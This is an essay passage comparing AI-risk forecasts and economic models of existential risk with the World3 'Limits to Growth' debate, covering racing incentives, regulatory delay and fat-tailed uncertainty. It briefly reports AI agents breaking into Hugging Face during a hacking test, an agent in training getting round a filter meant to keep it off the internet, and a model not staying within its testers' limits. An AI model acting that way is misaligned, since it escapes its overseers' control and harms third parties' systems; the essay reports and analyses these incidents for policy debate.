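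Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster growth usually improves the odds of survival, because the world passes through the dangerous period sooner and becomes willing to pay for safety earlier. In their example, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they say the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. Growth above that rate adds risk.

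The conclusion depends on a planner who chooses the best policy for everyone. Carl Shulman, whom a commenter quotes under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected to an earlier draft because it treated policy on these risks as a single decision by the whole world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of their own in which the response doesn't keep up. Safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, cutting the risk by a factor of (1 + t)² after t years, while technology raises it by (1 + t)^k. The total risk over all time is

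$$\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt = \frac{1}{1-k}\quad\text{for } k<1$$

With k at 0.5 the total is 2, so the chance of survival is 14 percent. If k is 1 or more the total is infinite, and nobody survives. Speeding up technology is fatal here because the response does not speed up with it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that an AI's values may become fixed before people realise how dangerous it is, in which case people might never respond.

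According to the forum post *Summary*, Thorstad also objected that the early draft made risk depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version partly answers this by letting technology raise the risk directly, but it still requires that people can buy safety by consuming less.

Some data fit the idea that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions the rising share of spending that goes to health and the growth of research on alternative energy. But health care is weak evidence about AI, because patients benefit from the care they buy, whereas anyone who pays to make AI safer shares the benefit with the whole world.

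### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that people will respond adequately to the risks of AI. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to rebuild them and reorganise the work. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and expect adoption to be slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm. For example, researchers who checked a program that hospitals were using to predict sepsis found that it missed two-thirds of cases. People can notice such failures at each stage, and customers, courts and regulators can punish the companies responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to concentrate on *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it.

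*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar recommendation with a different argument. The cost of developing a given AI capability falls over time, so it becomes harder to control who has it. Societies then have to avoid harmful uses, defend against them or repair the damage. This is an argument that people need to adapt, but it doesn't establish that they will do so in time.

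The AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in July 2025 in the post *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their disagreement depends heavily on where the danger arises. Slow adoption gives people much more time to respond if the harm comes from products that spread through the economy than if it comes from a system that a company is still training or testing, as in *AI 2027*. An incident in July 2026 was of the second kind. METR reported that August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts could not have delayed this, though the incident was far from a catastrophe.

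### Racing and delay

The opposing case starts from the fact that nobody charges a developer for the danger it creates. If the people who decide on safety spending count only a fraction m of the loss, V in Jones's equation becomes mV, and in his baseline case they spend nothing unless m is above about 24 percent. The owners and staff of an AI company are a tiny fraction of the people at risk, so on this calculation they would spend nothing on the danger to everyone else unless conscience, the law or their customers made them. Jones says that the actions of AI companies have huge external effects, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

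Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that pauses alone loses revenue and its lead, and the world gains little if a rival builds the same system a few months later. For example, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the pledge that month and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

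Delay was also the reason that responses came too late in World3. For AI, the simplest measure of delay is how far the technology advances between a decision and its effect. If capability doubles every d months and a response takes L months, capability grows by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

before the response begins. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. New York's law on the most capable AI models takes effect in January 2027, about nine months after legislators settled its final text, which allows growth of almost fivefold. The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems were due in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that legislators had moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The shorter postponement allows a sixteenfold increase. A longer time horizon isn't the same thing as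 greater danger, so these figures show how out of date a rule may be and not how much harm will follow.

The time left for a response can also shrink suddenly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50 percent chance that an AI able to replace human researchers would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues expected it in 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Kokotajlo's simulations had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by then. Legislators who had planned around the August forecast would have had about a year less to act than they expected.

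### How developers and governments responded in 2026

Events in 2026 count against any model in which nobody responds. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

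OpenAI acted faster the second time. On 20 September an agent in training got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet. Within five days, according to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set. This is the kind of learning from small accidents that Carlsmith allowed for and Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

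But these responses were short, and most of them followed incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, a successor to the shelved model, by late November. After Anthropic's pause, METR estimated that progress at the company had doubled in speed. The pauses may have prevented accidents, but they don't seem to have slowed the field for long.

Governments mostly chose voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). No court can enforce it. Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. A voluntary accord does little to change the incentive to race, because a company that breaks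 its promise risks only its reputation.

Some developers asked for stronger rules. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, he followed it with a second essay on what legislation should contain. By early December OpenAI had agreed to admit evaluators in some form and proposed a public measure of progress that companies could use to pace themselves. These steps make it easier to see how fast companies are going, which any agreement would need, but they do not limit the speed.

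So the evidence so far suggests that models leave out a real response, but also that this response is weak. It is a poorer guide to how people would respond to a serious catastrophe. Companies paused for a few weeks over incidents that did them little harm, and governments might do much more after an accident that killed people. Governments might also have less time to act. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz himself thought it somewhat less likely than not that even an AI able to replace human researchers would arrive in 2027.

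### When people heed a warning

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. eoinaldo gives the example of early Covid-19 models, which assumed that nobody would take precautions. People then took precautions, partly because of the models. He calls this the Lucas critique, but the economist Robert Lucas made a somewhat different argument in 1976, that relationships measured under one policy may not hold under another because people change their expectations when the policy changes.

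His main example was inflation and unemployment. Suppose that the unemployment rate, in percent, is

$$U = 6 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^{e})$$

where π is inflation and π^e is the inflation that people expect. In years when people expect none, 4 percent inflation goes with 4 percent unemployment. A government that reads this in the data may decide to keep inflation at 4 percent permanently. Once people expect it, they build it into their wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 6 percent.

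Forecasts of AI face this problem when someone uses them to judge a policy. The AI Futures Project changed its model in 2026 partly to simulate limits on compute. But researchers measured the trends behind the model in years when companies could train as much as they could afford. If a government capped compute, companies might put more effort into algorithms that need less of it, and the old rate of algorithmic progress might no longer apply. Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and constraints instead of their past habits. Jones, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner, do this, but they assume a single decision-maker who chooses well.

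A forecast defeats itself when people believe it and prevent the outcome. The warning then looks wrong, even if it was right. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the chance of disaster is 90 percent when nobody acts and 10 percent when people act. If it is false, there is no danger. When nobody acts and no disaster follows, the probability that the warning was true falls from 50 to 9 percent. When people act and no disaster follows, it falls only to 47 percent, because disaster was unlikely whether or not the warning was true.

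This is hard to apply to real cases, such as the highest of the widely used scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. eoinaldo notes that many climate researchers now think that scenario implausible, partly because renewable energy became cheap and governments adopted climate policies. The warnings may have helped bring about those policies, but emissions figures alone are not enough to tell how much the warnings contributed.

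Forecasters can also misuse the argument by claiming that people listened when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. That claim needs evidence that people did what the forecasters recommended. World3's defenders lack that evidence, because Herrington found that the world had stayed far from the model's stabilised run. The AI Futures Project cannot use the claim to explain why events by August 2026 had moved at only 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, because the main pauses began that summer.

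The same question will arise if 2027 ends without an AI that can replace human researchers. The forecast assumed no substantial slowdown, and critics and defenders could disagree about whether a few weeks of paused training was substantial. The forecasters could settle much of this beforehand by using their model to state how many months of delay each kind of pause should cause.

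## Does a weak model show that the danger is small?

If a model's numbers are guesses, the model is a poor reason to expect a disaster, but that doesn't show that a disaster is unlikely. Nordhaus, one of the harshest critics of the world models, wrote in 1992 that it would be reckless to dismiss environmental worries out of hand. Boys had cried wolf by mistake before, he said, but that "does not mean that the woods are safe". He also held that the future of growth was an empirical question, so critics could not settle it just by finding faults in a model.

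### What a false alarm is worth

Suppose there is a wolf in the woods on one night in ten. A boy cries wolf on 90 percent of those nights and on 5 percent of the others. When he cries, the chance of a wolf is 67 percent. The villagers then learn that he really cries on 90 percent of all nights, whether or not there is a wolf. They now learn nothing from his cry, so the chance goes back to 10 percent, not to zero.

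People who reject a model go back to whatever they had reason to believe without it. Sometimes they had almost no other reason to expect what the model predicted. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine themselves predicting an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody has any other reason to expect aliens, so a reader who rejects the number can ignore the possibility.

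The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be a reason for concern about AI even if every timeline model failed. Pollution was a similar case in the 1970s, when Solow rejected World3 but still wanted governments to tax polluters.

Some critics overlook the difference between the chance of one scenario and the chance of a catastrophe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calculated how likely the detailed story in *AI 2027* was to come true. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, a newsletter post, reports that he gave each of eight conditions a 5 percent chance, multiplied them to get 0.0000000039 percent, and called the result "indistinguishable from zero". The multiplication assumes that the conditions are unrelated. Even if they were, the result would be the chance of that one story, which can be far lower than the chance of a catastrophe, just as one lottery ticket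 is far less likely to win than some ticket is. The post itself avoids this mistake. It calls *AI 2027* unsuitable as a basis for policy but says that the underlying worry about rapid progress deserves serious attention.

Showing that a model is sensitive to its numbers does not show that the outcome is safe, either. In Nordhaus's simple growth model, living standards rise indefinitely when technical progress is slightly above the threshold he calculated, and decay when it is slightly below. He also built a toy economy in which more workers bring diminishing returns and higher incomes bring more births. Output per head followed a regular cycle when the two coefficients that set output were both 3.5, but fluctuated without any pattern when they were 4.0 and 4.1. Nordhaus took this as a reason to be humble about predicting complex systems, and the lesson applies to reassuring predictions too.

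Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (2025) lacks that humility. It describes how a Dutch newspaper obtained a draft of *The Limits to Growth* in August 1971 and ran the headline "Disaster threatens the world". It also claims that degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of economies, would be worse for humanity than any climate catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The failure of past predictions cannot support a claim about every such catastrophe. That would require knowing how bad the worst climate outcomes could be, and nobody has measured the damage at 6 °C of warming.

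### Weitzman's fat tails

In 2009 Weitzman, who had commented on Nordhaus's paper in 1992, gave a mathematical reason why ignorance should not reassure us. Suppose a forecaster expects 3 °C of warming and knows that her possible errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The chance of more than 7 °C is then about 0.003 percent. If she knows only that the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 °C, the chance is about 0.19 percent, some sixty times higher. Her best guess is still 3 °C, but an extreme outcome is more likely because she is less sure of her model.

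A distribution has a *fat tail* if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that people can never learn enough about rare events to rule fat tails out, and that the worst cases can then dominate the whole calculation. A simplified version shows how. Let c be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and suppose that the chance of ending up below c is $c^k$, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, and η measures how much more. The expected value of a dollar saved for that future, compared with a dollar today, is

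$$\int_0^1 c^{-\eta}\;k\,c^{\,k-1}\,dc=\frac{k}{k-\eta}\quad\text{if } k>\eta,\ \text{and infinite otherwise}$$

The table takes η as 2.

| k | Chance that consumption falls by more than 90% | Expected value of a dollar saved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | $3 |
| 2.1 | 0.8% | $21 |
| 2 | 1% | Infinite |

An economist could not determine from the record of past disasters whether the chance of disaster is 0.8 or 1 percent. Yet that difference determines whether people should save a good deal for the future or give up nearly everything they have. Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem.

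Nordhaus answered in a published commentary, quoted in the blog post *Slow steam, fat tails and a dismal theorem* (2014), that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and on what people value. In the simplified version these are k and η. For the result to be infinite, consumption must also be able to fall all the way to zero. If it can never fall below 1 percent of today's level, the last row of the table becomes about $10. If the floor is 0.01 percent, it becomes about $19. The floor makes the result finite, but the result still depends on the floor's level, which nobody has observed.

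His conclusion was more modest than his attacks on the world models. He wrote that the data often "speak softly or not at all" about extreme events, so reasonable people can disagree and no evidence will settle the matter. In 1992 he had called the argument over growth empirical, but here he accepted that some empirical questions have no answer yet. He added that deep uncertainty surrounds virtually every issue humanity faces, and that the only remedy is to keep studying all the data and theories.

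That last remark shows the weakness of Weitzman's theorem as a guide to action. If climate change, AI and a badly chosen attempt to prevent either could all cause unbounded losses, the theorem gives no way to choose among these risks. The blog post hints at this by mentioning Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies faith no matter how small the chance that God exists.

For AI takeover, a simpler argument does most of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that anyone assessing a risk must allow for the chance that the assessment is wrong, and that this chance often matters most when the estimated risk is low. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 0.1 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is mistaken, in which case the risk is 5 percent. The total is

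$$0.9\times0.1\%+0.1\times5\%=0.59\%$$

which is almost six times the original estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reasonable, but they point out that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong. A forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice has to guess that number.

Bates argues that the true risk from AI is probably low. This does not contradict Weitzman, because Bates's argument is about the typical case and Weitzman's is about the average loss.

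### Guesses that look like measurements

The opposite mistake is to justify a costly policy with a number because it looks like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people are used to probabilities that come from a solid method, so they trust a risk with a figure attached more than one described in words. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* calls the use of equations to make speculation seem credible "mathiness". Scoring rules may also inflate the numbers, because they barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives a zero probability to something that then happens gets a score that no later forecasts can make up for, so someone unsure whether a risk is 0.1 or 3 percent does better to report the higher figure.

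Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts, but not to researchers or private companies using them. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm everyone who benefits from open models in order to prevent a danger that is still speculative.

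The policy that the *Limits* team drew from World3 was far more costly. In their 1992 sequel, the modellers proposed that the world settle for an average industrial output of $350 per person a year. They said this was about South Korea's level and could provide the material comforts of Europe. Nordhaus found that South Korea's yearly output per head was $7,190, and that $350 was closer to living standards in Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows told him that he had misread the figure, which referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted it and got about $1,900 of total output per head, still less than half the world average. He wrote that at the published figure the world could not afford to slow global warming or to develop technology that saves resources. He also quoted the economist Wilfred Beckerman, who said that the best and probably the only way for most countries to get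 a decent environment was to become rich.

The number matters because the model gave it a standing it would not have had as an opinion. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that the recommendation was built into the design of the scenarios. It fairly describes the published runs, in which every path that assumed growth, capitalist or socialist, led to collapse, and only stabilising the world avoided it.

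### What should guide policy instead?

Nordhaus thought that even the best economic models could only frame questions for empirical work. He listed the questions he had in mind:

- how much scarce resources and land slow growth;
- how fast technical progress offsets them;
- how population responds to rising incomes;
- how easily labour and capital can replace resources, land and pollution control.

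This programme is better suited to problems that develop slowly and produce evidence along the way than to AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that reducing uncertainty should be a leading aim of policy, alongside resilience. They argue that drastic measures based on the idea that superintelligent AI will be hard to control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience helps with most disasters, including cyberattacks and accidents, because people can recover from them. It helps much less against a permanent loss of control, which by definition leaves no chance to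 recover. Whether their advice is enough therefore depends on how likely that outcome is, and they decline to give a probability for it.

Defenders of forecasts reply, as the *Limits* team did in 1973, that people have to make decisions before a validated model exists. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz similarly complains that titotal held *AI 2027* to the standards of a physics model before anyone could use it for life decisions. He has a point about personal decisions, because a student choosing a career has to assume something about the next ten years, and a rough forecast may be better than none. But a government that restricts other people has to justify itself to them, so it needs more than a rough forecast.

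Some decisions, though, require only a rough number. In Jones's model, spending on AI safety becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 0.24 percent. Carlsmith's range of 1 to 40 percent lies above that threshold, so people who accept his range could agree to spend something without agreeing on the exact risk. The sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12 percent lies below it. The comparison is loose because the three figures cover different outcomes and periods, but it shows that an unreliable probability can be good enough when all the plausible values fall on the same side of the threshold, and not when people disagree about which side the risk is on.

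The two camps also disagree less about what to do now than about the long run. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and co-authors (2025) report substantial agreement on near-term policy. They expected AI to remain a normal tool until the possible arrival of a much stronger general AI, and to be too unreliable for high-stakes settings until at least 2029. Governments can adopt the measures both sides agree on without deciding whose model is right. A long pause in development is a harder decision, because its value depends on the part of the forecast that nobody has validated.

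### Who has compared AI forecasts with World3?

Few people have compared AI risk models with World3 in print, and those who have mostly compared the warnings and the people who gave them, not the equations. The most direct comparison is *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. It used *Limits* as a test case for whether anyone could usefully prepare for AI decades ahead. MIRI's head, Luke Muehlhauser, gave the work to the researcher Jonah Sinick and promised in advance to publish their emails.

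*Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick 2013), a collection of emails, shows Sinick making the mistake that this section began with and then correcting it. He first decided that the book had been doomed from the start because its authors had missed the apparently obvious point about substitution, were all about 31 or younger, and included only one person with a strong record. He counted this as evidence against MIRI's own ability to forecast AI, since its staff were also young and inexperienced, and he considered the matter closed. Muehlhauser asked whether the book had been badly wrong, and whether its authors had missed substitution or had reasons to think it would not help. He wrote that he and Sinick could not draw any lesson without knowing that.

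Sinick then read most of the book, found that it discussed substitution at length, and changed his mind. Its authors argued that even with unlimited resources, growing use would bring growing pollution, and that the cost of removing pollution rises steeply as the amount left approaches zero. He now thought that the book was careful and that both critics and admirers had misrepresented it. But he overcorrected when he said that it made few if any strong claims, since it also said that growth would "certainly" stop within a century. In *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material*, he added that the book's authors, like MIRI, were facing an unprecedented threat that could arrive with little notice. A reader replied that both groups took exponential trends very seriously while most of society ignored them.

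Sinick examined one modelling question, substitution. He did not look at World3's parameters or how sensitive the model was to them. He did not compare World3 with any particular AI model, and Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts did not yet exist when he wrote.

Later writers have said less about the modelling. Butterick's *The collapse of complex societies* places people who fear AI in the same serious tradition as *Limits*. It describes several of World3's runs and notes that a recalibrated version still produces a collapse, but it does not test any AI forecast against the model. It also summarises the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's view that no country could safely slow its own economy because its rivals would then dominate it. AI companies and governments now face the same problem when they consider pausing alone.

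Big Think's *Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come* predicts that history will prove Yudkowsky as wrong as Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who in the late 1960s expected overpopulation to bring disaster within fifteen years. Ehrlich was not one of World3's authors, and his mistake is not evidence about AI. The article's other argument, that Yudkowsky misunderstands the technology, does concern AI.

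The failure of *Limits* has served as an argument for worrying about AI. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* appears to quote a defender of longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now. The passage cites *Limits* as proof that planning around short-term predictions has a terrible record, and concludes that the huge stakes of an existential threat outweigh the uncertainty of long-range forecasts. But World3's runs extended to 2100, so *Limits* is a strange example of short-term prediction.

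Two other works come close to the comparison but don't make it. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) considers using World3 to study data centres' use of resources, which concerns AI's effect on the environment, not the risk of losing control of AI. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* criticises the use of parameters without empirical validation, much as Nordhaus did in 1973, but never mentions World3.
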